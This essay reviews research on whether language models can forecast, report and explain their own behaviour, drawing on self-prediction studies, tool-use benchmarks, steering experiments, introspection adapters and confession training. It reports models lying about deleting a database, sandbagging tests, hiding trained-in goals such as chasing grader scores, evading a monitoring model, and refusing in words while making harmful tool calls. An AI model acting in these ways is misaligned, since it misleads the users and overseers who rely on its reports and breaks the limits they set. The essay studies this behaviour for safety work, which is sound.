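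One of the tasks Naphade and colleagues used comes close to asking a model about an intention before it has formed. They recorded how often a model chose each side of an ethical dilemma after reasoning in writing, then asked it to predict its eventual choice without written reasoning. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its reasoned choices than its snap answers were, so it may have anticipated where its deliberation would lead. But in a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, they found that asking for a prediction spread the model's attention more widely over the text, and they conjecture that this produces a more careful analysis of the dilemma. If so, GPT-5.2 might have come closer to its reasoned choices just by giving the dilemma more thought, without any foresight about itself.

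*Do frontier LLMs know what they know* describes a test that doesn't require the model to say anything about itself. The model sees a multiple-choice question it has answered before, but not the answer it gave. The researchers tell it, sometimes falsely, that its answer was wrong and that it must choose a different one. To comply reliably, the model has to work out what it would have answered. Several models changed their answers more often than when the researchers said only that the first answer had been lost. The success was limited, though, and the answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 also became more random. Those two may have been varying their choices without identifying which one to avoid.

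### Forecasting a tendency

Users often want to know about a tendency, such as whether an agent lies under pressure, and not about a single word. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested forecasts of this sort on nine evaluations:

- treating people differently in decisions such as loans because of their demographic group
- giving up a correct answer when a user insists on another
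- answering exam questions correctly
- choosing an exam answer the model believes is wrong because it earns more points
- using a forbidden tool under mounting pressure
- breaking an airline's policy when a customer pushes for it
- handing that customer over to a human
- asserting something the model doesn't believe
- blackmail, leaks and similar acts when the model's goals are under threat

The study counted twelve models. Six were small or medium-sized, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each run with and without reasoning.

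Each evaluation has many conditions. In the one that tests whether a model gives up correct answers, each condition is an exam subject. The researchers asked the model 20 questions in each subject, insisted that a different option was right, and recorded how often it abandoned a correct answer. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between these rates and the model's forecasts across subjects. The correlation is 1 if the forecasts rise and fall exactly in step with the rates, and 0 if the two have no linear relationship.

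Correlation doesn't measure whether forecasts are too high or too low overall. If the file agent deletes old backups in 10, 20 and 60 percent of runs on three servers, and forecasts 0, 10 and 50 percent, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though every forecast is 10 points too low. An agent that forecasts 0 for all three scores zero because its forecasts don't rank the servers by risk. Llama-3.3-70B likewise forecast that it would never give up a correct answer in any subject. Blandfort and Pawar therefore measured errors in level separately.

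A low score could also come from poor measurement, since 20 questions give only a rough estimate of a rate. For each model on each evaluation, the researchers estimated a noise ceiling, the correlation a perfect forecaster could expect given the random error in the measured rates. They left out cases where the ceiling was below about 0.71 or the model behaved the same way in every condition.

There also has to be something about the particular model to know. All models find some exam subjects harder than others, so a model could forecast its own results fairly well from general knowledge. To estimate how much of a behaviour is specific to one model, Blandfort and Pawar used

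$$1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

where $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and $c$ is the noise ceiling. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that it accounts for. If $r_{\text{pool}}$ is 0.6 and the ceiling is 0.9, the ratio is two thirds and its square is four ninths, so about 56 percent of the reliable variation is specific to the model.

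The share was about 4 percent for exam accuracy and reached about 97 percent for behaviour under the airline's policy. Failing to show self-knowledge about exam accuracy means little, because there was hardly anything to know. Behaviour under the airline's policy leaves much more room for self-knowledge, though the 97 percent figure is rough because the final test had only seven conditions. The formula gives only an upper limit, because a model could behave in a stable and distinctive way without being able to report it.

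### A theory of AI agents

The table shows the average correlations between forecasts and behaviour.

| Who made the forecast, and about whom | Information given | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | A description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model, about capable AI agents in general | A description of the situation | +0.16 |
| The model, about itself | Its own measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 |
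| Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | The same measured rates | +0.28 |
| The model, about itself | The exact test items | +0.24 |
| The model, about capable AI agents in general | The exact test items | +0.28 |
| Other models, each about itself (averaged) | The exact test items | +0.35 |

More information helped, but asking about the model itself did not. The two questions gave similar results (+0.24 and +0.28), and the difference is well within the margin of error. The models seem to have a theory of how AI agents behave, which they apply to themselves.

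The +0.35 comes from averaging many models' answers, which cancels out random errors, so the average would probably beat a single model's answer even if each model did know a little about itself. A fairer test compares one model's forecasts with the behaviour of each model in turn. Forecasts that models made from the exact items correlated 0.27 with their own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour, so self-knowledge could account for very little of the correlation.

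The models' forecasts may reflect a little self-knowledge. When Blandfort and Pawar controlled for the average behaviour of other models, forecasts based on the exact items still had a partial correlation of +0.12 with what the models did. But a model could also achieve this by judging the items well, without knowing anything about itself. Frontier models' self-reports were not clearly better than those of smaller models, although the margin of error was too wide to rule out a modest gain.

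Models forecast lower rates of harmful behavior for themselves than for AI agents in general. The difference averaged 15 percentage points when they worked from a description and 9 points when they saw the exact items. For exam accuracy, where a high rate is desirable, they forecast higher rates for themselves.

Models aren't always wrong to forecast better behaviour from themselves than from AI agents in general. When given a description of the situation and asked how often they would choose a wrong exam answer for extra points, the models understated their own rate by only 2 points, while their forecasts for AI agents in general were 31 points too high. But their forecasts of how often they themselves would use forbidden tools under pressure were 42 points too low. Forecasts could also depend heavily on how bad the behaviour sounded. In a preliminary test, a small Gemini model forecast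 that it would take the extra points 75 percent of the time, but its forecast fell to zero when the question stated that this meant picking the wrong answer for points.

### Training on a record of one's own behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar also tried to train four models to predict their own behaviour. They chose a tendency that varies a lot between models, which is how much more often a model endorses a behaviour when that means answering "yes" than when it means answering "no". After training on records of their own answers, all four models predicted this tendency better, but the training had also changed the tendency. A trained model's predictions could therefore partly describe how it behaved before training.

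Apparent gains in self-prediction are hard to interpret when training also changes the behaviour being predicted. On the test of demographic bias, the correlation between Llama-3.3-70B's forecasts and its behaviour rose by 0.22 after training. The correlation between its behaviour and the average behaviour of other models also rose, by 0.13, because training had made Llama more typical. That leaves a gain of 0.09 that might reflect self-knowledge. There was no consistent gain on the other evaluations.

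When repeated on Llama-3.3-70B, the training that Binder and colleagues had used raised the model's accuracy at predicting its own responses to single prompts from 45.8 to 73.6 percent. But it hardly improved the model's forecasts of its broader tendencies, whose average correlation was 0.18 before and 0.19 after. So a model's ability to predict its own response to a given prompt seems to be separate from its ability to predict how it tends to behave.

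Blandfort and Pawar offer a hypothesis to explain this, though they didn't look inside the models to test it. While a network processes a prompt, its activations already carry information about the coming response, so training only has to teach the model to read that information out. A rate across hundreds of situations isn't represented in the activations for any one of them. Training can at best teach the model the rate as a fact, which goes out of date when the behaviour changes.

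### What a poor forecast can show about an intention

An agent could correctly report what it intends to do in a particular run without knowing how often it acts that way across many runs. Suppose the file agent deletes old backups in 30 percent of runs on one server and 60 percent on another, and that in each run it decides early and doesn't change its mind. If asked during each run, it could answer correctly every time. If asked in a fresh conversation how often it deletes backups on each server, it might have no idea. Conversely, an agent that had studied its own logs could give both rates exactly but be unable to say, halfway through a run, what it was about to do.

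In *Strangers to Themselves*, models forecast their behavior in one conversation and acted in others. The correlation between forecasts and actions was near zero, so a model's advance claim that "I would never do that" is poor evidence about how that particular model will act. The result can't show that models misreport the intentions they have, because they had no present intention to report when they made the forecasts.

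The results are also evidence against the idea that models usually answer such questions by privately working out their response to each item and reporting it. On five of the evaluations, each model saw everything it would have to respond to, so if it had used this method, its forecasts should have fitted its own behaviour clearly better than other models' behaviour. The evidence is limited because a model that reasons at length before acting can't easily rehearse that reasoning in advance, and one rehearsal doesn't show how often a partly random process produces a given result. On the other evaluations with long interactions, the models saw only the opening, so they also had to predict what the other participants would do.

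In a preliminary test, Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict the exam accuracy of other models, which were identified by name. The forecasts matched the forecaster's own results (+0.28) better than those of the model being predicted (+0.21). This hints at recomputing, since reading the questions may have led the forecaster to try answering them itself. The evidence is weak, however, because a similar advantage in the preliminary data disappeared in the final test.

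The models may also have answered a question about frequency as if it were about policy. When the researchers gave six of them a description and asked how often they would do something, 72 percent of the answers were exactly zero, compared with 49 percent when the question was about AI agents in general. The written replies often stated a policy ("I would not") when the question was about "you", and gave an estimate otherwise. Some of the zeros may therefore be bad forecasts but sincere statements of policy, like the gambler's decision not to gamble tonight. Still, an intention in Bratman's sense guides what an agent does, and a stated policy that a model regularly breaks has little influence on its actions.

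### Three ways for words and acts to part

Suppose the file agent says it will keep the backups and then deletes them.

When an agent does something other than what it said it would do, it may have predicted its own behaviour incorrectly. In that case, the agent hadn't decided what to do when the user asked, so it gave an estimate. Better information about the agent, such as its past behaviour, would make these estimates more accurate.

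The agent may have planned to keep the backups and then changed its plan when the disk filled up. If so, copies of the agent whose disks never fill up should keep the backups.

If an agent says it won't delete the backups and then deletes them, the process that produced its answer may not have influenced which command it chose. In that case, researchers could change the answer, or whatever inside the model produces it, without changing how often the agent deletes the backups.

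Comparing what a model says in one conversation with what it does in another can't separate different kinds of mismatch. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) gave five models the same harmful requests in an ordinary chat and in a setting with working tools. With tools, the models acted on some of the requests they refused in chat, from 10 percent of them for Command-R to 52 percent for a Qwen model. This is closest to a failed forecast, since anyone who relied on the refusals would have predicted the actions badly. But the models weren't contradicting themselves at any one time, and the tools may have changed how they interpreted the requests.

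### Refusing and doing it anyway

The contradiction is sharper when a model's words and actions come from the same session. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on requests that were clearly wrong but sounded like office work, such as filtering out female job applicants. Each request came in five languages, with and without various kinds of social pressure. The models had 21 ordinary tools, such as one for processing candidates, none of them harmful in itself. In one case, Qwen3-14B tried to arrange a bribe while objecting that bribery was illegal.

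Of about 194,000 trials, 16,822 included a substantive tool call, meaning one that could change something and contained at least one real instruction. Another model, o4-mini, read the tested model's final text and calls. It classified 86 percent of these trials as plain compliance and 8.57 percent as harmful calls with a refusal or an ethical objection. In most of the rest, the tested model had used the tools for something else, such as alerting the compliance department.

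The 8.57 percent is a share of cases with substantive calls, and the contradictions make up less than 1 percent of all trials. About half of them came from two Meta models, Llama-4-Scout and Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-4-Scout refused or objected in half of its substantive-call cases, while several other models never did. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 made no substantive calls, so their rate is undefined.

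The exact rate of contradiction is uncertain. One of the researchers labelled 83 Portuguese cases by hand and judged that only two thirds of the contradictions o4-mini had identified were real, and that it had missed others. Correcting for both errors gives an estimate of 12.89 percent, with a range of about 5 to 24 percent. When the researchers replayed the calls in a simulated company, 69 percent of the contradictory cases changed the company's files, records or settings.

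*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six frontier models and found cases in all of them where what the model said it would do contradicted what it did. In 219 of these cases, the instructions had told the model to check that an action was authorised before calling any tool.

A model that objects to an act while carrying it out doesn't necessarily misreport its intention. It may correctly say that bribery is illegal and arrange a bribe anyway. But a refusal such as "I can't do that" tells the user that the act won't happen, so the model contradicts it by going ahead.

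The published rates in both studies combine refusals that came after a harmful call with refusals that came in the same message as one. The researchers judged the model's final text, which the model could write after several rounds of calls. A refusal after a harmful call might reflect a change of course, if the model declined to go further, but it would still mislead a user who took it to mean that nothing had happened. If the refusal and the call came in the same message, the model had little time to change course, so it is more likely that the text wasn't controlling the action.

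### Praise with a pay cut

A model's words and actions can also diverge in subtler ways than a refusal. In *Language–Action Decoupling*, Zhang, Febbo and Saini (2026) simulated a small trading firm in which Llama-3.3-70B played every role. A manager reviewed two traders and divided a fixed pot of capital between them. It wrote the reviews and set the amounts in a single output, so it had no chance to change its decision in between.

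The researchers used lists of phrases to classify reviews as praise or criticism. Of 1,080 reviews, 224 had a clear tone and came with a change in the trader's capital.

| | Capital cut | Capital raised |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | 66 | 129 |
| Criticism | 24 | 5 |

In 66 cases, the manager praised a trader while cutting the trader's capital. These cases don't necessarily show that the praise was insincere. The manager praised nearly everyone, and if tone and capital had been unrelated, about 78 reviews would have combined praise with a cut, so the two tended to agree. The pot was also fixed, so one trader could gain only if the other lost. The manager could therefore sincerely praise a good trader and still give more money to a better one.

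The reviews did leave things out. When the firm's founder told the manager that capital would depend on performance, the average gap between the traders' shares of the pot of 2.0 rose from 0.55 to 0.85, but only 0.3 percent of the manager's messages contained an explicit threat to take capital away. Zhang and colleagues describe the risk as understatement rather than deception. Their phrase lists missed some threats, and they studied only one model, but it seems right that a reader who looked only for threats would have missed how unequal the shares had become.

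The traders also kept private notes, which helped to predict whether a trader would withhold useful information from its colleague in the same round, but not in the next one. Phrases such as "will not share" may have expressed an intention that the trader was about to carry out.

### Moving the judgement without moving the act

To show that a model's statement doesn't govern its action, researchers have to change what produces the statement and check whether the action changes too. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Says Block, Still Acts* with three open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. They described a workplace task in which one possible action was feasible but against the rules, then either asked the model whether to allow or block that action or had it choose what to do next. In some cases, the model judged that it should block the action but still preferred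 to take it.

When the models chose an action, their activations still carried information about which actions the rules permitted. A probe trained on activations from the judging task distinguished permitted from forbidden actions fairly well when the researchers applied it to activations from the choosing task.

Chen and colleagues then steered the models using directions they found in the activations. One direction reliably pushed the model's judgement towards "block", and another pushed its choice away from the forbidden action. Adding the judgement direction while the model was choosing shifted its preference only 1.0 to 3.6 percent as much as adding the action direction did. They measured preference by the probability of each possible action and didn't have the models carry the actions out.

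They also put the judgement and the choice into a single text, so the model wrote "block" before choosing. When they strengthened the internal judgement just before that word but kept the word the same, the later choice changed no more than it did after a random disturbance of the same size.

This is the best evidence so far that a model's statement can fail to control its action, but the models judged what should happen and never said what they intended to do. In the Mistral model, the researchers also replaced the activations behind the judgement with those from a matching case under a different policy. The model's preference hardly moved when it still wrote the same verdict, but shifted strongly when the verdict switched between "allow" and "block". For that model, the written verdict influenced the choice much more than the internal judgement behind it, as one would expect of an agent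 that commits itself by answering.

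## Training in a known preference, and training models to report it

Suppose the company's engineers train the file agent on thousands of examples of choosing which of two folders to delete. In each example, a secret formula picks the folder, giving a lot of weight to age, a little to size, and negative weight to name length. When the engineers later ask the agent how much each of these matters to its choices, they can check its answer against the formula.

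In the hint experiments, the cause of an answer was in the prompt, where a second model could have spotted it. In the forecasting experiments, a model could do fairly well just by knowing how AI agents usually behave. Neither the prompt nor that general knowledge would help a model work out a formula that the engineers chose at random and never showed to the agent. The engineers still have to check that the agent learned the formula, because an agent that had failed to learn the rule about long names would be right to say that it ignores them, even though the formula takes them into account.

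### Choosing for Macbeth

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. A character's two options always differed on the same five attributes, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. The character then preferred whichever option $o$ had the higher total

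$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\, o_i$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of attribute $i$ and $o_i$ is the option's value on that attribute, converted to a common scale.

As an example with only two attributes, suppose Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 80 and floor area a weight of −40, so he likes high ceilings and dislikes large condos. Condo A has values of 0.9 for ceiling height and 0.8 for floor area, and condo B has 0.5 and 0.1. A's total is 72 − 32 = 40 and B's is 40 − 4 = 36, so he chooses A. If A's floor area value were 1.0, its total would drop to 32 and he would choose B.

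Someone who saw only these two choices could work backwards to the weights. A beats B by 0.4 on ceilings in both cases, and by 0.7 and then 0.9 on area, so the choices imply

$$0.4\,w_{\text{ceiling}} + 0.7\,w_{\text{area}} > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.4\,w_{\text{ceiling}} + 0.9\,w_{\text{area}} < 0$$

Both can hold only if the weight on area is negative, the weight on ceilings is positive, and the ratio of the two is between −0.57 and −0.44. The true ratio is −0.5. More choices would narrow the range but would not determine the absolute size of the weights, because doubling both leaves every choice the same. Real models don't follow a formula perfectly, so Plunkett and colleagues used logistic regression, which finds the weights that make the observed choices most probable.

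They trained each model on 50 choices per character without showing it the weights. They then had it make 50 new choices per character and used those choices to estimate its actual weights, which correlated 0.84 with the intended ones for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, they showed it more pairs and asked how heavily it was weighting each attribute, without letting it state a choice, so that it couldn't infer the weights from its own choices.

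The table shows how well the weights that the models reported correlated with the weights they used.

| Preferences | Model giving the report | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in | Original model, before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained in | After fine-tuning on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Trained in | After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Not trained in | After fine-tuning on choices | 0.46 | 0.40 |
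| Not trained in | After further training on accurate reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models' reports were almost unrelated to the new weights, so common sense about condos can't explain the correlations of 0.54 and 0.50. The fine-tuned models had learned something about their preferences that they could report in numbers, without being trained to report it. Their reports were still rough, since a correlation of 0.54 accounts for about 29 percent of the variation in the weights, but measurement error would have kept the correlation below 1 even if the reports had been perfect.

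Someone with a record of the model's choices would identify its preferences more accurately than the model reports them, as the researchers' regression shows. Asking the model is more useful when there is no such record, or when nobody knows which attributes to include in the regression.

### Practice at reporting

To get the higher figures, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports for 50 of the characters and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the two groups. They used the random weights as the correct answers, rather than the slightly different weights the models had learned. The learned weights probably differed in the direction of common sense (most people would like a larger condo), so a model trained to report them might have improved just by giving more conventional answers.

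The researchers also asked about 100 new characters whose preferences they had not trained in, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. Training improved these reports too, so it taught the models more than a set of answers. But these preferences were not set by random weights, which makes them easier to guess. A model's untrained ideas about what someone wants in a cereal are probably conventional, and a second model might guess them. The training may also have taught the models to turn a vague sense of what matters into numbers between −100 and 100, which would improve their reports without giving them better access to how they choose.

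People have done about as well on a similar task. Plunkett and colleagues, citing a 2025 study by Morris and colleagues, report that the highest correlation so far between people's reported weights and the weights behind their choices is about 0.80. This is much better than what Nisbett and Bellows found when they asked readers what had affected their view of a job applicant. The human result is not directly comparable with the result for models' trained-in preferences, because nobody can fine-tune people to have random preferences. A person who says she cares more about rent than about ceiling height may be relying on years of watching herself choose, or on knowing what people like her can afford.

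### A preference and its description

Models can also describe broader tendencies. Lindsey summarises an experiment in which Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to make risk-seeking decisions. When asked to describe their predisposition when choosing between two lotteries, the models gave answers such as "Risk-seeking", although nothing in the conversation hinted at this tendency.

Lindsey thinks they could do this only by using privileged access to their own internals. Plunkett and colleagues are more cautious about both Betley's results and their own. They didn't test whether their models were introspecting, and they point out that fine-tuning on choices might have taught the models to give accurate reports as a side effect. In the text that models learn from, people who take big gambles tend to talk like gamblers. Training that makes a network more likely to pick the risky lottery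 could therefore also make it more likely to call itself risk-seeking, even if the network uses no information about how it picks lotteries.

If the same training produces the preference and the description separately, one can later change without the other. Suppose engineers train the file agent to favour deleting old folders, and it learns to say so. If later training reverses the preference but leaves the description alone, the agent will still say it favours deleting them. Its original report was accurate, but it never depended on the preference.

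Some experiments train so small a part of the model that it has little capacity to learn a description separate from the behaviour. Lindsey reports that Wang and colleagues taught a model to seek risk by training only a steering vector, and the model could still describe the tendency. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a tiny set of added weights was enough to produce such descriptions, and that one vector could reproduce the full effect on behaviour.

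Lindsey takes the steering result as evidence that these descriptions come partly from an introspective mechanism. I think it is stronger evidence that the choices and the descriptions share a cause. A vector that represents something like "risk" could push a model towards the risky lottery in one conversation and towards the word "risk-seeking" in another. This would resemble Lindsey's example of a model that says it is thinking about love because somebody is stimulating its representation of the word.

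### Explanations that follow the behaviour

Researchers can test whether a report depends on a preference or was only learned alongside it by changing the behaviour while keeping the training reports fixed. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) did roughly this in *Introspective Coupling*, using an accident of training.

They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions that contained a hint such as "Hint: A", and recorded its answers with and without the hint. They then trained it to say how its answer would change if the hint were removed. The correct explanations came from those recorded answers and stayed the same throughout. Because training a model to explain itself tends to change how it answers ordinary questions, they added a penalty for such changes:

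$$\text{loss} = \text{error in the explanations} + \lambda \times \text{drift from the original answers}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how heavily drift counts. The penalty limited the drift without stopping it. On about one question in seven, the model's answer with or without the hint was no longer what it had been.

These questions can show whether the model has memorised its training explanations or is explaining its current behaviour. Suppose the model originally answered A with the hint and B without it, so the training explanation was that removing the hint would change the answer to B. After training, the model answers B either way. If it had memorised the explanation, it would still say that its answer would change, but if it is explaining its current behaviour, it should say that the answer would stay the same.

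When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations and the model gave one of them, it gave the one that fit the new behaviour 79 percent of the time. The figure was 82 percent on a task where the model judged whether a Reddit user had behaved badly, depending on whether the story was in the first or third person. It was 63 percent on a task where the model refused a request or not, depending on the user's stated role. The model had never seen a correct explanation of its new behaviour.

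Guo and colleagues also checked whether the new behaviour had just become easier to explain. They trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen3-8B to explain the changed model. Its explanations were right 78.5 percent of the time, compared with about 88 percent for the changed model's explanations of itself. Because both models started from the same weights, this comparison largely answers Song and colleagues' objection that Binder's experiment compared very different models.

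In another test, they trained a model to answer nonsense questions in an invented language, without giving it any explanations for those questions. The model could then say correctly, 90.5 percent of the time, how removing the hint would change its answers. A model without the nonsense training predicted those answers no better than chance.

A model's reports don't always follow its behaviour. When Guo and colleagues removed the penalty, the model's behaviour drifted much further, and its explanations fitted the original behaviour better than the new behaviour. They suggest that explanations follow a model's current behaviour only if the training explanations are mostly true of it. When they controlled the share of true training explanations directly, the model's explanations followed its own behaviour if the share was at least 70 percent, but not if it was only 60 percent.

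That hypothesis can't fully explain the results. Explanations from a Llama model agreed with Qwen's only 53 percent of the time. A Qwen model trained entirely on the Llama explanations still explained itself better than it explained either original model, though its accuracy fell to 69 percent. Guo and colleagues found further evidence against their hypothesis when they varied the learning rate, and they describe their account as incomplete.

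Their tests of the network's activations fit the idea that the model recomputes its answer in order to explain it. They copied activations from one question into another and measured the effect on the answer and on the explanation. Copies that shifted the answer tended to shift the explanation as well, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. A question about the hint also includes the original question, so the model has all the information it needs to work out what it would say without the hint.

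This is good evidence of a grounded report about a disposition, but the kind of report is narrow. The researchers always named the possible cause and asked only what difference it made, whereas the passers-by who chose the stockings would have needed to think of position themselves. Each model was also trained on the same kind of question it was later tested on. Guo and colleagues do not claim that their models have metacognitive awareness, and they say it remains to be seen whether explanations would stay accurate in a model that had learned to deceive.

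### Explaining one's own activations

In an earlier study by much the same group, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain what happens inside a network. They started with features, which are directions in a model's activations that respond to particular kinds of text. A feature that responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" might stand for city names. The researchers inserted a feature from Llama-3.1-8B into another copy of the model, where a word's representation would normally go, and trained that copy to describe the feature. They also trained other models to describe the same features.

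Llama's descriptions of its own features scored 76.2 out of 100 for similarity to the reference descriptions, compared with 70.3 for those from Qwen3-8B and 63.9 for those from Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model. Llama reached between 71 and 89 percent of its final performance, depending on the measure, when trained on only 0.8 percent of the available features.

Li and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged access to their own internals. But the older Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, so it described Llama-3.1-8B's features as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself did. The large model's score rose to 74.1 after the researchers trained the layer that converted the features into that model's format. Li and colleagues also propose that a model explains another's activations well when its own activations are similar.

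If so, the advantage on this task could come from compatibility. A network can use a vector more easily if similar vectors already play a similar role in its computation, whether the vector came from that network or from a sibling. The advantage wouldn't show that the network normally monitors its own features.

Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how Qwen's answers would change in two situations. When the researchers replaced some of Qwen's activations, Qwen predicted the outcome exactly 64.0 percent of the time and Llama 54.1 percent. When they removed a hint from the question, the figures were 83.4 percent for Qwen and 58.1 percent for Llama. Without training, Qwen scored 5.0 percent on the first task and 8.9 percent on the second.

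The hint task involves only text, so the format of the activations can't explain Qwen's advantage there. A rival model more like Qwen might have closed the gap. *Would this change your answer?* found no such advantage for the same two models on claims about their behaviour, so how researchers set the task probably matters too.

Li and colleagues trained only the explainer and kept the model it explained fixed, so the trained Qwen was describing Qwen as it was before training. They chose this setup because they think explaining existing models is more useful, but they concede that it isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense.

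### Adapters that make a model describe itself

Training a model to report its behaviour can change that behaviour, so Blandfort and Pawar recommend measuring the behaviour again after training and comparing the model's reports with the new measurements. Another option is to leave the model as it is and attach an adapter, a small set of extra weights that engineers can switch on or off.

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026) made 4,760 variants of a model. Each had a hidden topic, such as the NBA, that it brought up only when a message began with a secret code. They trained one adapter on 4,660 of the variants to make them name their topics. On the other 100, the answers for Qwen3-4B scored 4.76 on a scale from 1 to 5.

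The same adapter did not work on variants that had instead learned about a news story. Goel and colleagues also trained an adapter to name the secret code, and it failed on all 100 test variants for each of the five models they tried. Getting a model to report what it tends to do seems easier than getting it to report what triggers the behaviour. They suggest that a network can recognise a code without being able to produce it.

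Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, extended the method to a much wider range of behaviours. They trained the adapter in three steps:

1. They fine-tuned hundreds of variants of one model, usually Llama-3.3-70B, each with a known behaviour. One played down fire risks, for example, and another added errors when a user asked it to fix spelling.
2. They attached the same adapter to each variant in turn, asked general questions such as whether it had any unusual characteristics, and trained the adapter to produce the correct description. The variants' own weights stayed fixed.
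3. They collected reports from variants left out of the second step, had another model score them for accuracy, and trained the adapter to prefer accurate reports to invented ones.

The adapter was tested on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours, such as subtly promoting Russia's geopolitical interests, and were trained not to admit to them. An AI investigator could question each model, use one of several tools, and make ten guesses about what it was hiding. With the adapter, at least one guess was right in 59 percent of investigations, compared with 53 percent for the next best tool and 44 percent for the best of the other tools that look inside the model. With the adapter, 50 of the 56 models gave at least one correct description of their hidden behaviour.

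The adapter was less good at getting a model to report the purpose behind its behaviours. One test model had 52 behaviours that all served a single hidden goal, which was to get high scores from the system that graded it in training. The model reported 16 of these behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it, but it never mentioned the goal. The goal is closer than the individual behaviours to what a user wants to know when asking about an intention.

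### False reports

The figure of 50 out of 56 counts correct reports but not false ones. Shenoy and colleagues say their adapter has a high false-positive rate. When they attach it to a model without any trained-in behaviour, it tends to describe behaviours from its own training.

Their results on sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, show why this matters. The UK AI Security Institute had made two models that sandbag, and ten earlier methods had failed to identify them reliably. With the adapter, these models claimed some form of sandbagging in 33.0 percent of their responses. Models from AuditBench that don't sandbag made the same claim 15.8 percent of the time. If one model in ten sandbags and an engineer hears this claim in a single response, the chance that it is true is

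$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.330}{0.1 \times 0.330 + 0.9 \times 0.158} \approx 0.19$$

So the report nearly doubles the engineer's suspicion, which is a reason to investigate further, but the report is still much more likely to be false than true. Asking the model again would help only if it didn't keep making the same mistake.

A model's reports also depend on the examples used to train the adapter. In one comparison, test models with harmful behaviours gave correct descriptions 25.6 percent of the time with adapters whose training included a group of harmless variants, and 40.5 percent of the time with adapters trained without that group. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that many examples of harmless helpfulness had made the adapter less likely to report harm. A report is therefore partly a guess based on what the models in the adapter's training were like.

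Llama may also be unusually likely to confess. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked the ordinary Llama-3.3-70B about four behaviours from AuditBench that nobody had trained into it, including making up citations. Llama falsely confessed to each behaviour on 17.5 to 20 percent of the questions, while two Qwen models did so on no more than 2.5 percent.

Despite the false reports, the adapter must be picking up real information about the models. It was fixed before the tests, so it can't have stored facts about behaviours it hadn't been trained on. A very small version, applied at one layer of Qwen3-14B, kept 68.9 percent of the full adapter's performance. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that adapters bring out knowledge that models already have in some usable form. They say future work would need to test whether this amounts to introspection in Binder's sense.

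### Training models to confess

Some false denials are not caused by a lack of self-knowledge. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) cites a news report that a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live company database and lied about it when the user asked. If the deletion was in the agent's transcript, the agent had the information it needed to answer honestly.

Researchers tried to make models more honest through simple fine-tuning. They wrote 385 factual questions and trained GPT-4.1 on two short conversations about each. In one, the assistant answered correctly, and in the other it answered incorrectly. In both, the user asked whether the answer was true, and the assistant told the truth. The training didn't mention hidden plans or secret instructions.

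They then gave the model long tasks, each with a secret objective in its instructions and an order to keep it confidential. When booking travel for a group, for instance, it had to use only American Airlines, even though this cost far more. Afterwards they asked whether it had a hidden objective, and scored its answers with

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the share of its admissions that were true and $R$ is the share of hidden objectives that it admitted. The original GPT-4.1 never admitted one, so it scored 0. After training it scored 0.98, and it almost never confessed when it had no hidden objective. Further questions brought out between 28 and 100 percent of the details of the objective, depending on the task.

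The model revealed more when the first question was multiple-choice, and more often gave denials or refused to answer when the questions were open-ended from the start. It also revealed less about whether its behaviour was harmful, perhaps because earlier training had made it less likely to describe itself as harmful.

This is an impressive gain in honesty, but it isn't evidence of access to a hidden decision process. The objective was written in the model's instructions, so any model that could read them could have reported it. The confessions also didn't depend on what the model had done. It completed the secret objective in 45 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the task, but confessed to having the objective almost every time. If somebody had secretly told the file agent to delete the backups, an agent trained like this would probably admit to the instruction even if it had decided to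 ignore it. The user would want to know about the instruction, but might wrongly conclude that the backups were gone.

The training also did not make the model behave better. The model carried out its secret objectives, and avoided detection by a monitoring model, about as often as before.

OpenAI has trained models to write a separate confession after their main answer. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes this work, in which Joglekar and colleagues (2025) rewarded honesty in the confession separately from success at the task, so that admitting how it reached an answer would not reduce a model's reward for that answer. The trained models rarely failed to report misbehaviour.

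### Whether the speaker is still the agent

Both kinds of confession training change the weights that the model acts with, so they could in principle affect how it does its tasks. *Split Personality Training* avoids this by training the honest reporting into an adapter that is switched off while the model writes its main answer. The training then can't change how the model behaves, but the report comes from a slightly different system than the one that acted.

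Suppose the file agent has an odd habit of deleting old backups on Fridays. It reports no unusual habits when run on its own, but describes this one when an adapter is attached. The agent that users normally talk to still gives the wrong answer, so it would be misleading to say that the agent knew about the habit all along and has now admitted it.

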